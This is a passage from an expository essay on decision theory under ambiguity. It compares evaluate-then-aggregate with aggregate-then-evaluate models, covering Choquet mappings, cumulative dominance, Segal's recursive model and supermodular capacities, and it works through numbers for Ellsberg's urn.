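The third condition, R3, has the most content. Replacing T's payments with their square roots gives a new act that pays 3 on blue, 2 on red and 1 on yellow. R3 requires this act to have the same chances as T, namely 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42. The same holds if we apply any other continuous, strictly increasing utility function to T's payments. The chances can therefore depend on which colours pay more than which others, but not on how much more.

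Their Theorem 1 establishes that D satisfies R1, R2 and R3 exactly when it is the Choquet mapping of some continuous capacity. (Continuity matters only when there are infinitely many states. With three colours, every capacity is continuous.)

T illustrates the main steps of the proof. Suppose D gave T some chance of paying $6, an amount that T never pays. Some utility function leaves 1, 4 and 9 unchanged but moves 6 to 7. Applying it doesn't change the act, so the distribution must also stay the same, but R3 requires the chance on $6 to move to $7. Repeating the argument for $7 and so on would require the same positive chance on infinitely many amounts, which is impossible. So D can give a positive chance only to amounts that the act pays.

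A $1 bet on an event A therefore has a distribution with only two possible payments, $1 and $0. Let ν(A) be the chance of $1. R1 ensures that a larger event never has a smaller ν, so ν is a capacity.

Any act with finitely many payments is a sum of such bets. T consists of $1 for certain, another $3 on red or blue, and another $5 on blue. No two of these bets rank a pair of colours in opposite ways, and Van Oosten and Wang show that under R3 the distributions of bets with this property add up position by position. The lowest 42% of T's distribution is therefore $1, the next 33% is $1 + $3 = $4, and the top 25% is $1 + $3 + $5 = $9. This is the Choquet distribution of T. R2 then extends the result to acts with infinitely many payments.

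### From choices to the model

Nobody can observe D directly, so a condition such as R3 is hard to test as it stands. Van Oosten and Wang's Theorem 2 starts from choices instead. It uses the spinner, or any equally rich source of known odds, and five axioms:

- *Monotonicity*: an act that pays at least as much in every state is at least as good.
- *Risk conformity*: two unambiguous acts with the same distribution are equally good.
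- *Strict risk monotonicity*: if one unambiguous act never pays less than another, apart from events with probability zero, and has a positive chance of paying more, it is strictly better.
- *Continuity*: if a bounded sequence of acts approaches X in every state and all of them are at least as good as Y, then X is at least as good as Y. The same holds with "no better than".
- *Cumulative dominance*: if, for every amount t, a bet on X paying more than t is exactly as good as a bet on Y paying more than t, then X and Y are equally good.

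The first four axioms guarantee that every event has exactly one matching probability and that some statistic γ represents choices among acts with known odds. But they do not determine how the bettor values an act such as T, which is ambiguous and has more than two payments.

Cumulative dominance fills this gap. Suppose a spinner act pays $9 on 25% of the dial, $4 on another 33% and $1 on the remaining 42%. T pays more than $4 on blue, and the spinner act does so on 25% of the dial. The bettor finds blue and that 25% equally good to bet on. T pays more than $1 on red or blue, which likewise matches 58% of the dial. The two acts also match at every other amount, so by cumulative dominance they are equally good. Because the spinner act has known odds, γ can value it. Every ambiguous act can be matched in this way to a spinner act, whose distribution the Choquet mapping produces.

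A preference satisfies the five axioms exactly when it combines a Choquet mapping with a statistic (Theorem 2). The capacity is unique and consists of the bettor's matching probabilities. The statistic γ is unique up to an order-preserving relabelling. Bets with a single prize therefore determine the bettor's whole response to ambiguity, and choices among known distributions determine the statistic. The axioms place no restriction on γ beyond the two conditions that define a statistic.

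Cumulative dominance implies that if a $1 bet on blue is exactly as good as a $1 bet on a quarter of the dial, then a $6,000 bet on blue is exactly as good as a $6,000 bet on a quarter of the dial. An experimenter can test this. Someone who becomes warier of unknown odds as the stakes rise violates the axiom. That person could still aggregate first, but the mapping would violate R3.

The theorem is about patterns of choice and doesn't show that anyone follows these steps mentally. Van Oosten and Wang find aggregate-then-evaluate simpler and more natural in their urn example, but say they cannot be certain which order better describes how real people think.

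### What was already there in 1994

Much of this construction dates back to Sarin and Wakker's *A Simple Axiomatization of Nonadditive Expected Utility* (1992), which combined unambiguous events, whose probabilities add up, with ambiguous events, whose weights need not add up. They derived Choquet expected utility using their main axiom, cumulative dominance, which they presented as stochastic dominance adapted to uncertainty.

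Two years later, Sarin and Wakker (1994) dropped expected utility in *A General Result for Quantifying Beliefs*. They derived what they called a *cumulative capacity functional*, which uses a capacity to turn an act into a cumulative distribution, then values that distribution with any function that respects stochastic dominance and a form of continuity. This is the Choquet version of aggregate-then-evaluate, restricted to acts with finitely many payments. They obtained ν(A) by matching a bet on A with a bet on an unambiguous event, as with the spinner above.

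Sarin and Wakker impose the sure-thing principle only on unambiguous acts with two consequences, which is enough to give the unambiguous events ordinary probabilities. Extending the principle to all unambiguous acts turns γ into expected utility and the model into Schmeidler's.

As an example of something else that γ could be, they give a weighted average of utilities in which a function w makes some payments count for more than their probability alone would. If pᵢ is the chance that the Choquet mapping gives to payment zᵢ, the value is

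Σ w(zᵢ) pᵢ u(zᵢ) / Σ w(zᵢ) pᵢ.

With u linear in money and w(z) = 1/√z, small payments weigh more and T is worth $2.75 instead of $4.00.

The direction in which one adds up events matters. Sarin and Wakker's axiom compares the events of getting a given payment or better. They discuss a variant by Nehring that compares the events of getting a given payment or worse, while still judging likelihood by bets on winning. This variant forces ν(A) and ν(not A) to add up to 1, which rules out Ellsberg's pattern. In the capacity above, blue and not-blue add up to only 0.86, so B's chance of paying nothing, 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, differs from the 0.61 that ν gives to red or yellow.

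Van Oosten and Wang present aggregate-then-evaluate as new. They credit Sarin and Wakker with inspiring the Choquet mapping and with cumulative dominance, but they do not cite Bommier's 2014 "dual approach". Their own contributions include Theorem 1, the explicit contrast between the two orders, and the extension of the Choquet model to acts with infinitely many payments.

### Rank-dependent utility and source theory

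Because γ is free, a bettor can show the Allais pattern with known odds and the Ellsberg pattern with unknown ones. Let γ be rank-dependent utility, with the weighting function ψ(p) = p² and utility linear in money. B is then worth 6 × 0.25² = $0.38, and T is worth

1 + 3 × 0.58² + 5 × 0.25² = $2.33.

The bettor first replaces the unknown chance of blue with 0.25, then squares 0.25, as this bettor does with any known probability.

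Amos Tversky and Craig Fox introduced this two-stage approach in 1995. Van Oosten and Wang (2025) gave it an axiomatic basis in a companion paper, *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source*. Buchak had recently proposed another axiomatic basis, which includes the existence of matching probabilities among its axioms. Van Oosten and Wang assume the known odds from the start. This lets them prove that matching probabilities exist, which is the result that *Aggregate then evaluate* relies on. The drawback is that their theory assumes the bettor accepts the spinner's stated odds, whereas Sarin and Wakker derived the probabilities of unambiguous events from choices.

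Another possible γ averages the certainty equivalents of several bettors with different attitudes to risk. Van Oosten and Wang use exponential utility for this. A risk-neutral bettor values B at $1.50, and one with utility −e^(−z/2) values it at $0.54, so a person who weights the two equally values it at $1.02. This statistic is appealing because adding the same independent gamble to two unambiguous acts never changes which one is better.

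*Source theory* (Baillon, Bleichrodt, Li and Wakker, 2025) further specifies the capacity. A source is a group of events that come from the same mechanism, such as the colours in one urn. Within a source, the bettor has ordinary probabilities, and a function specific to that source turns them into matching probabilities. Someone might judge black and red equally likely in an urn of unknown mix but match each with a known chance of only 0.4. The function's shape can express both an overall dislike of the source and *insensitivity*, a tendency to treat unlikely and likely events as more alike than they are.

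This makes the capacity much easier to describe, but a single function cannot handle the three-colour urn, because if ν depended only on an underlying probability, Ellsberg's pattern would lead to the original contradiction. The known colour and the unknown ones so have to count as different sources. Ellsberg's two-urn example fits the theory more naturally. Van Oosten and Wang's capacity has no such structure, so it fits both examples but requires measuring more numbers.

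### Mappings that start from the compositions

A bettor who aggregates first can still consider the urn's possible compositions. They can build a representative distribution from the act's possible distributions, as long as they combine the distributions themselves and not their values.

One cautious way is to take the *first-order infimum*, which is the best distribution that all the possible distributions dominate. For every amount, its chance of exceeding that amount is the lowest among the possible distributions. Suppose the bettor thinks the urn holds between 20 and 40 blue balls. The lowest chance that T pays more than $4 is 20/90, and the lowest chance that it pays more than $1 is 50/90. The infimum therefore gives $9 with chance 0.22, $4 with chance 0.33 and $1 with chance 0.44, and its expected value is $3.78.

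This is a Choquet mapping whose capacity assigns each event its lowest probability in the set. The capacity used earlier comes from the same rule if blue's share of the urn can be anything from 25% to 38.7%, ignoring the fact that the number of balls must be whole. For any act on this urn, one composition gives the lowest chance at every amount. If the share of red is unknown too, the worst composition can differ from one amount to another, and the infimum then need not be the act's distribution under any single composition.

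Averaging *quantiles* gives a different kind of mapping. A quantile is the payment at a given position when a distribution runs from its worst outcomes to its best. Suppose the bettor considers only two compositions, with 20 and 40 blue balls, and averages B's payments position by position:

| Position in the distribution | 20 blue balls | 40 blue balls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 5/9 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
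| Next 2/9 | $0 | $6 | $3 |
| Top 2/9 | $6 | $6 | $6 |

The representative distribution includes a 2/9 chance of $3, although B never pays $3. The mapping therefore breaks R3 and lies outside the Choquet family, but it satisfies R1 and R2. Averaging the probabilities instead would give a 1/3 chance of $6. Both distributions have an expected value of $2, but averaging quantiles makes an ambiguous act look less risky, so with square-root utility the certainty equivalent is $0.86, compared with $0.67 when probabilities are averaged.

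Van Oosten and Wang use this mapping to show that a preference for diversification does not imply ambiguity aversion. They call a mapping ambiguity averse if a single set of probabilities would give every act a distribution at least as good as the one the mapping gives. This mapping gives a bet on blue a 4/9 chance of paying something and a bet against blue a 7/9 chance, so the probabilities of blue and not-blue would have to be at least 4/9 and 7/9. These add up to more than 1, so no such set of probabilities exists and the mapping is not ambiguity averse.

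Yehuda Izhakian's *expected utility with uncertain probabilities* starts from the same ingredients as the smooth model, namely a set of compositions and a weight for each. The difference is what the bettor is cautious about. Izhakian (2017), in *Expected utility with uncertain probabilities theory*, defined attitude to ambiguity as attitude to mean-preserving spreads in probabilities, that is, to changes that make a probability more uncertain while keeping its average the same. Fu, Melenberg and Schweizer (2023), in *Comment on "A theoretical foundation of ambiguity measurement"*, give a formula that makes the order of steps clear. In the urn's terms, it is

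chance that D(X) exceeds t = Υ⁻¹( Σ μ(x) Υ(Pₓ(X > t)) ),

where Pₓ is the probability under composition x, μ(x) is the weight of that composition, and Υ is an increasing function. The bettor then applies expected utility to the resulting distribution. A concave Υ expresses ambiguity aversion.

Let Υ be the square root. If the urn is known to hold 30 blue balls, the chance of blue is 0.333. If it holds either 20 or 40 with equal weight, the formula gives 0.324, and if it holds either 0 or 60, it gives 0.167. The average number of blue balls is 30 in all three cases, and only the spread differs.

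With equal weights on all 61 compositions, blue and yellow each get 0.293, while red or blue gets 0.652. For a risk-neutral bettor, B is worth $1.76 and Y is worth $1.47, the same as in the smooth model with a square-root φ. T has the distribution $9 with chance 0.29, $4 with chance 0.36 and $1 with chance 0.35, and is worth $4.42. This is again a Choquet mapping, since the formula applies the same rule to the event X > t for every act. An economist could use the formula to derive a capacity from beliefs about the compositions instead of measuring it event by event.

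The formula must use the chance of exceeding an amount. Fu and colleagues point out that applying the same concave function to the chance of falling at or below that amount produces ambiguity seeking. On the urn, the square root would then give B a 0.652 chance of paying nothing. The chance of blue would be 0.348, which is higher than the one third given by a plain average.

Izhakian's larger aim was to measure how ambiguous an act is without reference to anyone's tastes. *Shadow Probability Theory and Ambiguity Measurement* (Izhakian, 2012), an early version of the theory, proposed four times the variance of the probability of winning as the measure. On the 90-ball urn with equal weights, this measure is about 0.153 for a bet on blue and for a bet on red-or-yellow, and zero for a bet on red and for a bet on blue-or-yellow.

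Many empirical studies in finance have since used a related measure from his 2020 paper, but Fu and colleagues found a flaw in the proof that connects it to the preferences. In their example, the measure ranks two acts in the opposite order from the ambiguity-averse preferences it is supposed to represent. They do not think this invalidates the empirical results, since the measure is still zero only when there is no ambiguity. They also found mistakes in the definition of the preferences, but these were easy to correct, so their criticism does not affect the mapping.

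## When do the two orders agree if the compositions are averaged?

A bettor who attaches a weight to each composition can either average the act's values across compositions (evaluate-then-aggregate) or average the act's distributions and then evaluate the result (aggregate-then-evaluate). Both orders lead to the same choices if the statistic is expected utility.

### Why the order doesn't matter for expected utility

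Write μ(x) for the weight of composition x, and Pₓ(z) for the chance that the act pays z under it. Averaging the expected utilities gives

Σₓ μ(x) [Σ_z Pₓ(z) u(z)].

The utility u(z) is the same under every composition, so the sum can also run over compositions first:

Σ_z [Σₓ μ(x) Pₓ(z)] u(z).

The bracket now contains the average chance of the payment z, so the second line is the expected utility of the averaged distribution. The proof uses only the fact that expected utility is linear in probabilities, so it holds for any urn, any act and any utility function.

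If the 61 compositions have equal weights, the average chance of blue is 30/90, or one third. A risk-neutral bettor values B at $2 whether they average x/15 over the compositions or compute $6 × 1/3. With square-root utility, B's expected utility under composition x is √6 × x/90, and its average is 0.82, which equals √6 × 1/3.

Only the average composition matters to such a bettor. Someone certain that the urn holds 30 blue balls makes the same choices as someone who thinks it is equally likely to hold none or 60. As Evren (2024) points out in *Second-Order Representations*, news about the urn can still make them disagree about the chance of drawing blue. If both learn that the urn has fewer than 40 blue balls, the first still gives blue a chance of one third, while the second concludes there are no blue balls.

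Averaging the distributions is an instance of the *reduction of compound lotteries*. A compound lottery is a lottery whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries. Here the composition determines the ticket, and the draw determines the payment. Reducing the lottery means multiplying the probabilities along each path, then adding the results for paths that end in the same payment. A bettor who puts weights on the compositions and reduces the lottery gives blue a single probability, and so cannot show Ellsberg's pattern. In an experiment reported in *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) found that showing the pattern was closely associated with violating reduction.

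### Three ways to lose the agreement

The two orders can disagree if a curved function φ is applied to the expected utilities before they are averaged, as in the smooth model, for example. With a square-root φ, the risk-neutral bettor values B at $1.76 instead of $2.

Another is to average certainty equivalents instead of utilities. For the bettor with square-root utility and equal weights, this raises B's value from $0.67 to $0.90. The bettor would then refuse a sure $0.80 in place of B, but would accept it when averaging utilities. Both procedures use expected utility as the statistic and differ only in whether they average it on the utility scale or in money. A risk-averse bettor who averages in money never values an act below its reduced form, because an extra unit of utility converts into more money at high utilities than at low ones.

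Van Oosten and Wang's formal definition of evaluate-then-aggregate uses a list of certainty equivalents. To match the other order, the aggregator ρ therefore has to convert each one back into utility before averaging.

The agreement also fails if the statistic isn't linear in probabilities, as in Menahem Yaari's *dual theory* of 1987. This theory is rank-dependent utility with utility linear in money, so a $1 bet that wins with chance p is worth g(p), where g is the weighting function. If g(p) = p², a fair coin toss for $1 is worth 25 cents.

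Now take a $1 bet on blue, and suppose that the chance of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3, with every value equally likely. (This is a continuous version of equal weights on the 61 compositions.)

- If the bettor reduces first, the chance is 1/3 and the bet is worth (1/3)² = 0.111.
- If the bettor averages the values, the bet is worth the average of p², which is (3/2) ∫₀^(2/3) p² dp = 4/27 = 0.148.

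The same $1 bet on red, which has a known chance of one third, is worth 0.111. The bettor is therefore indifferent between red and blue when reducing first, but prefers blue when averaging the values, contrary to Ellsberg's pattern.

### Segal's recursive model

When the values are averaged, the bettor treats uncertainty about the composition more leniently than uncertainty about the draw, distorting the chance of each colour but not the chance of each composition. Segal (1987), in *The Ellsberg Paradox and Risk Aversion*, proposed a model that uses the same statistic for both stages. He treated an ambiguous bet as a two-stage lottery and dropped the reduction axiom because, he argued, people regard the stages as distinct even though the first is imaginary. He kept a form of independence that lets the bettor replace each inner lottery with its certainty equivalent.

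Suppose the bettor thinks the urn holds either 20 or 40 blue balls, with equal chances. The steps for the $1 bet on blue are:

1. Apply g under each composition. The bet is worth (20/90)² = 0.049 with 20 blue balls and (40/90)² = 0.198 with 40.
2. Treat these two values as the prizes of a new lottery. It pays at least 0.049 for certain, and another 0.148 with chance 1/2.
3. Apply g again. The chance of 1/2 counts as 1/4, so the bet is worth 0.049 + 0.148/4 = 0.086.

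Reducing first would give 0.111. When every chance from 0 to 2/3 is equally likely, the value under the composition exceeds v with chance 1 − (3/2)√v, and applying g at both stages gives

∫₀^(4/9) (1 − (3/2)√v)² dv = 2/27 = 0.074.

The same calculation for Ellsberg's other bets, with a $1 prize, gives:

| Procedure | Red | Blue | Blue or yellow | Red or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce, then apply g | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
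| Apply g, then average | 0.111 | 0.148 | 0.444 | 0.481 |
| Apply g at both stages | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.444 | 0.333 |

Only the last row shows Ellsberg's pattern, although nothing in the model refers to ambiguity. The bettor applies one function g, which expresses pessimism about any chance of winning, to both the composition and the draw. For red, pessimism about the composition has no effect because the bet has the same value in every urn. For blue, squaring the chances within each urn raises the value from 0.111 to 0.148, and squaring the chances of the urns then halves it. This penalty for uncertainty about the composition is larger than the gain, so the bettor prefers red.

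More uncertainty about the composition doesn't always mean a lower value. Halevy illustrates Segal's model with an urn of ten red or black balls. The bettor thinks all ten are red with probability a, none is red with probability a, and five are red otherwise. With a $1 prize and g in place of Halevy's general function, a bet on red is worth

g(1/2) g(1 − a) + (1 − g(1/2)) g(a).

For g(p) = p², this is 25 cents at a = 0, falls to about 19 cents at a = 1/4, and is 25 cents again at a = 1/2. At a = 1/2, all the balls have the same colour, so the draw adds no uncertainty and g reduces the value only once. The value is the same whether all the uncertainty is in the draw or in the composition, a property called *time neutrality*.

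The smooth model lacks this property. A risk-neutral bettor with a square-root φ values the same bet at 50 cents when a = 0, 36 cents when a = 1/4 and 25 cents when a = 1/2. Both models evaluate first and violate reduction. But Segal's model satisfies time neutrality and violates expected utility for known odds, while the smooth model satisfies expected utility for known odds and violates time neutrality.

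### When does the recursive model predict ambiguity aversion?

A convex g alone does not guarantee that the bettor prefers known odds. Segal's main theorem, which covers bets with two possible payments and beliefs symmetric around their average, adds two conditions on *elasticity*, the percentage change in a function when its argument rises by one percent. The elasticity of g(p) must not fall as p rises, and the elasticity of 1 − g(1 − p) must not rise. The known bet is then at least as good as the ambiguous one. The function g(p) = p² meets both conditions, since its elasticity is always 2 and the elasticity of 1 − g(1 − p) falls from 1 to 0 as p rises.

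Acts with three payments can still reverse the preference, as Evren (2017) shows in *Cautious and Globally Ambiguity Averse*. In his example, an urn holds four balls, each dark blue, light blue, dark yellow or light yellow. There are as many dark blue balls as light blue, and as many dark yellow as light yellow. The bettor thinks the balls are equally likely to be all blue or all yellow.

Let g(p) = p², and consider an act that pays $1 on either blue, $4 on dark yellow and $0 on light yellow. If the balls are all blue, it pays $1 for certain. If they are all yellow, it is a coin toss for $4, which is also worth $1. The act is therefore worth $1 whatever the urn holds, and the second application of g changes nothing. If the bettor reduces first, the act pays $4 with chance 1/4, $1 with chance 1/2 and $0 with chance 1/4, and is worth

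1 × (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = $0.75.

So this bettor prefers the unknown urn to a known urn with one ball of each colour. Evren calls an attitude ambiguity averse if some known urn makes every act at least as good as it is on the unknown urn. For this bettor, no known urn does. A bet on any two of the four colours in the unknown urn is exactly as good as a coin toss, so the known urn would have to give every pair of colours a chance of at least 1/2. Only an urn with equal numbers of all four colours does that, and the bettor prefers the unknown urn to it. By this definition, the bettor is not ambiguity averse, despite showing Ellsberg's pattern on the 90-ball urn.

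Evren then proves that a statistic produces ambiguity aversion for every number of colours and every set of weights exactly when it satisfies *negative certainty independence*. Under this axiom, if a lottery is at least as good as a sure amount, it remains so when each is replaced, with the same probability, by the same third lottery. The idea is that a sure amount has a special appeal, which it loses when it becomes part of a lottery.

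The dual theory with g(p) = p² fails this test. Under it, a coin toss for $4 is worth exactly as much as a sure dollar. If a sure dollar replaces each of them half the time, the dollar is still worth $1, but the toss becomes a lottery worth $0.75.

David Dillenberger proved in 2010 that the axiom is equivalent to always finding a reduced lottery at least as good as the compound one. For a bettor who satisfies it, reducing first therefore never gives a lower value than Segal's procedure. Without the axiom, reducing first can give a higher or a lower value, even for someone who shows Ellsberg's pattern. Evren constructs an example with two colours, blue and orange. With one choice of his parameters, g is zero up to a chance of 0.4 and then rises in a straight line to 1, and the bettor thinks blue's chance is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4. A $1 bet on a known 50–50 urn is worth 0.167, and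 both ambiguous bets are worth less, 0.111 for blue and 0.056 for orange. But orange's average chance is 0.4, so reducing first would make the orange bet worth nothing.

Under a mild continuity condition, the statistics that satisfy the axiom are those of *cautious expected utility*. A bettor of this kind computes a lottery's certainty equivalent under each of several utility functions and keeps the lowest. The best-known example is Faruk Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment aversion, in which payments below the lottery's certainty equivalent get extra weight. If they count double, a $1 bet with chance p is worth p/(2 − p). A bet on red is then worth $0.20, and a bet on blue, with either 20 or 40 blue balls, is worth $0.18. On the four-colour urn, the coin toss for $4 is worth $1.33. An act that pays this amount on either blue is worth $1.33 on both the unknown urn and the known one, so the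 reversal disappears.

A model that predicts ambiguity aversion in every case may be unrealistic. Evren cites experiments in which people prefer unknown odds when a gain is unlikely. He recommends the axiom to economists who want a model that guarantees ambiguity aversion whatever the decision maker believes.

### The general condition

Two procedures can agree on one act by coincidence. Suppose the 90-ball urn holds either no blue balls or 60, with equal chances. Applying g(p) = p² at both stages then values the $1 bet on blue at (2/3)² × (1/2)² = 0.111, and reducing first gives the same value. Agreement on every urn, for every act and every set of weights, is a much stronger condition.

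To see what it requires, let γ be any statistic in its certainty-equivalent form, and let the bettor average h(γ) over the compositions, where h is some continuous, strictly increasing function. Take two distributions P and Q. Following the four-colour example, imagine an urn that holds either one set of colours or an entirely different set, and an act that pays according to P in one case and Q in the other. Give the first case weight λ. If both orders produce the same preferences, they must match the act with the same sure payment, so

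h(γ(λP + (1 − λ)Q)) = λ h(γ(P)) + (1 − λ) h(γ(Q)).

This makes h(γ) linear in probabilities. Any distribution with finitely many payments is a mixture of sure payments, and γ gives a sure payment z the value z. Therefore

h(γ(P)) = Σ_z P(z) h(z),

which is expected utility with h as the utility function. (Continuity extends the result to probabilities that no finite urn can produce.) The two orders agree for all acts and weights only if the statistic is expected utility and the bettor averages on the utility scale. The proof at the start of the section gives the converse.

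Segal's model applies the statistic twice instead of averaging, but Evren shows that it also satisfies reduction for every compound lottery only under expected utility. For any other statistic, he shows that there is some set of weights for which bets with two payments on a three-colour urn are enough to produce either Ellsberg's pattern or its opposite, in which the bettor prefers the unknown urn for every colour.

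## When do the two orders agree if the worst composition decides?

A bettor who has no weights for the urn's possible compositions can't average over them, but can still value an act by its worst case. Evaluate-then-aggregate values the act under every composition and keeps the lowest value, as maxmin does with expected utility. Aggregate-then-evaluate can take the infimum of the act's possible distributions under first-order stochastic dominance and value that.

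When the worst composition decides, whether the two orders agree depends mainly on which compositions are possible. The statistic matters much less than it does with averages, where the two orders agree in general only for expected utility.

### Why aggregating first never gives a higher value

Read position by position, from the lowest payment to the highest, the first-order infimum pays the least that any composition gives there.

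Every possible distribution then pays at least as much as the infimum at every position, so it dominates the infimum. Since a statistic never ranks a dominated distribution higher,

γ(infimum) ≤ min γ(distribution of X under composition x), over all x.

With finitely many compositions, the two sides are equal exactly when the infimum is the act's distribution under one of them. In that case, that composition gives the lowest value, which equals γ(infimum). Otherwise, every possible distribution strictly dominates the infimum, so even the lowest value is strictly higher than γ(infimum). This holds whichever statistic the bettor uses, so the orders agree on exactly the same acts for two bettors with very different attitudes to risk.

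### Why the orders agree on the 90-ball urn

Suppose an act pays r on red, b on blue and y on yellow. Replacing one yellow ball with a blue one moves a probability of 1/90 from y to b. If b is larger than y, each replacement gives a better distribution, so the act's 61 distributions rank by the number of blue balls, and the urn with no blue balls gives the worst one. If y is larger, the ranking is reversed, and if the two payments are equal, all 61 distributions are the same.

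The lowest distribution is the infimum because the other 60 dominate it. So the two orders give the same value to every act on the three colours, whichever statistic is used.

Act T, which pays $9 on blue, $4 on red and $1 on yellow, is worst when there are no blue balls. It then pays $4 with chance 1/3 and $1 with chance 2/3. Both orders give T a value of $2.00 for a risk-neutral bettor and $1.78 for one with square-root utility. If the bettor considers only compositions with 20 to 40 blue balls, the worst composition has 20, and evaluating first gives a risk-neutral bettor the same $3.78 found earlier for the infimum.

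### An urn on which they disagree

Now take an urn in which either all the balls are yellow, or half are red and half are blue. An act pays $0 on red, $3 on yellow and $6 on blue.

| Position in the distribution | All yellow | Half red, half blue | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half | $3 | $0 | $0 |
| Upper half | $3 | $6 | $3 |
| Expected value | $3.00 | $3.00 | $1.50 |

A risk-neutral bettor who evaluates first values the act at $3 under both compositions, and so at $3 overall. One who aggregates first is left with an equal chance of $0 or $3, which is worth $1.50. With square-root utility, evaluating first gives $1.50 and aggregating first gives $0.75.

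Neither possible distribution dominates the other here, because the all-yellow urn never pays $0 but also never pays $6. The infimum combines the other urn's chance of paying $0 with the all-yellow urn's zero chance of paying $6, although no urn the bettor considers possible has both.

Adding the compositions in between, which have some yellow balls and equal numbers of red and blue, would not help. The act has an expected value of $3 under each of them, so the infimum stays the same.

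### Which capacities have a worst-case form?

So far the bettor has started from a set of compositions. A bettor who aggregates first may instead start from a capacity ν, as in the Choquet mapping, without thinking about compositions at all. Van Oosten and Wang asked when such a bettor's choices could also come from a worst case over some set of models. They call a preference *distributionally robust* if some statistic γ and some set Q of probability assignments, all of which respect the known odds, satisfy

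X ≿ Y if and only if min γ(X under μ) ≥ min γ(Y under μ), with each minimum over μ in Q.

This is evaluate-then-aggregate with the minimum as aggregator. Their Theorem 6 establishes that a Choquet aggregate-then-evaluate preference has this form exactly when ν is supermodular:

ν(A) + ν(B) ≤ ν(A ∪ B) + ν(A ∩ B), for all events A and B.

In other words, adding a colour to a larger event must raise ν at least as much as adding it to a smaller one. The theorem puts no further condition on γ.

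The proof uses the *core* of ν, the set of all probability assignments that give every event at least the chance ν gives it. For example, the core of the capacity with 0.25 for blue, 0.28 for yellow and the known chance of one third for red consists of the assignments with exactly one third for red, between 0.25 and 0.387 for blue, and the rest for yellow.

Suppose first that ν is supermodular. For act T, the argument goes as follows:

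1. List the events on which T pays more than a given amount. These *upper sets* are blue, then red or blue, then all three colours. Each contains the one before.
2. Give each colour the amount that it adds to ν when it joins the list. These are the chances from the Choquet mapping: 0.25 for blue, 0.33 for red and 0.42 for yellow. This is a genuine probability assignment, and it matches ν on every upper set of T.
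3. Check that it belongs to the core. For any event A, add up what its colours received in step 2. Each colour joined at least as large an event there as it would if the colours of A were listed alone in the same order. By supermodularity, it therefore received at least as much, so the total is at least ν(A).
4. Under this assignment, T's distribution is exactly its Choquet distribution. Every other assignment in the core gives each upper set at least as high a chance, so T's distribution under it dominates the Choquet distribution. The lowest value over the core is therefore the aggregate-then-evaluate value, $4.00 for a risk-neutral bettor.

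With infinitely many payments there are infinitely many upper sets, but they are still nested. Van Oosten and Wang cite a known result that some assignment in the core matches ν on all of them at once.

For the converse, suppose the bettor's choices have a worst-case form over some set Q. Acts with known odds determine the statistic, so both forms must use the same γ. It then follows from bets with a single prize that ν(A) is the lowest chance of A over Q.

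For any act, some assignment in Q attains the lowest value. The act's distribution under that assignment dominates the Choquet distribution, and if the two orders agree, both distributions have the same value. A statistic must rank a strictly better distribution strictly higher, so the two distributions are the same. This single assignment therefore matches ν on all of the act's upper sets.

Now apply this to an act that pays $2 if A and B both happen and $1 if only one of them does. Its upper sets are A ∪ B and A ∩ B, so some μ in Q matches ν on both. Since μ gives A and B at least the chances that ν gives them,

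ν(A) + ν(B) ≤ μ(A) + μ(B) = μ(A ∪ B) + μ(A ∩ B) = ν(A ∪ B) + ν(A ∩ B).

So ν is supermodular.

The theorem also lets us read the chances 0.25 for blue and 0.28 for yellow as the worst cases for two different bets. Act B is worst when the blue share is at its lowest in the core, 25%, and act Y is worst when the blue share is at its highest, which leaves 28% for yellow.

### A larger set than the bettor was told

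The theorem lets an outside observer choose Q freely to fit the bettor's choices. It need not be the set of compositions the bettor was told about, as the urn that is either all yellow or half red and half blue shows. Let ν be the lowest chance of each event over those two compositions:

| Event | All yellow | Half red, half blue | ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
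| Yellow | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or blue | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blue or yellow | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On these events ν is supermodular, which means that for any two of them, ν of the union plus ν of the overlap is at least the sum of their values. The two sums are equal for some pairs, such as "red or yellow" and "blue or yellow", whose values add up to 1. Their union is certain, so it has ν = 1, and their overlap, yellow, has ν = 0.

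The core contains every assignment in which neither red nor blue has a chance above one half. In an urn of 100 balls, there can be 0 to 50 red balls and, independently, 0 to 50 blue ones. The core therefore contains 51 × 51 = 2,601 compositions, whereas the bettor was told of two.

One of the extra compositions has 50 red balls and 50 yellow ones. With this composition, the act that pays $0, $3 or $6 gives an equal chance of $0 or $3, which is the infimum. A risk-neutral bettor who evaluates first over all 2,601 compositions therefore values the act at $1.50, as does one who aggregates first over the original two. The two values match for every act on these three colours.

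Van Oosten and Wang correctly conclude from Theorem 6 that both frameworks can generate a broad class of common preferences. However, two people who use different frameworks and have the same preferences may have different information. If both accept that only two compositions are possible, their values for this act differ by $1.50.

### A capacity with no worst-case form

Even the 90-ball urn can produce disagreement once an act depends on something besides the colour. Toss a fair coin together with the draw, and consider an act that pays $6 if the ball is yellow and the coin lands heads, $3 if the ball is blue, and nothing otherwise. With x blue balls, its expected value is

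6 × (60 − x)/180 + 3 × x/90 = $2,

whatever x is. Evaluating first therefore gives a risk-neutral value of $2.

The chance of getting more than $0 is lowest when there are no blue balls, at 1/3. The chance of getting more than $3 is lowest when there are 60 blue balls, at 0. The infimum therefore pays $3 with chance 1/3 and $0 otherwise, so it is worth only $1. The compositions no longer form a ladder because an extra blue ball makes a moderate payment more likely and the highest payment less likely.

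This time no choice of Q can restore the match. Let A be the event that the coin lands heads and the ball is not red. Let B be the event that the ball is yellow with heads or blue with tails. Both have a chance of 1/3 under every composition. Their overlap is yellow with heads, which can have a chance of 0. Their union is blue, or yellow with heads, which can have a chance as low as 1/3. So

ν(A) + ν(B) = 2/3, but ν(A ∪ B) + ν(A ∩ B) = 1/3,

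and ν isn't supermodular. By Theorem 6, a bettor who takes the infimum over the 61 compositions has no worst-case form over any set of models, once acts can depend on both the coin and the colour.

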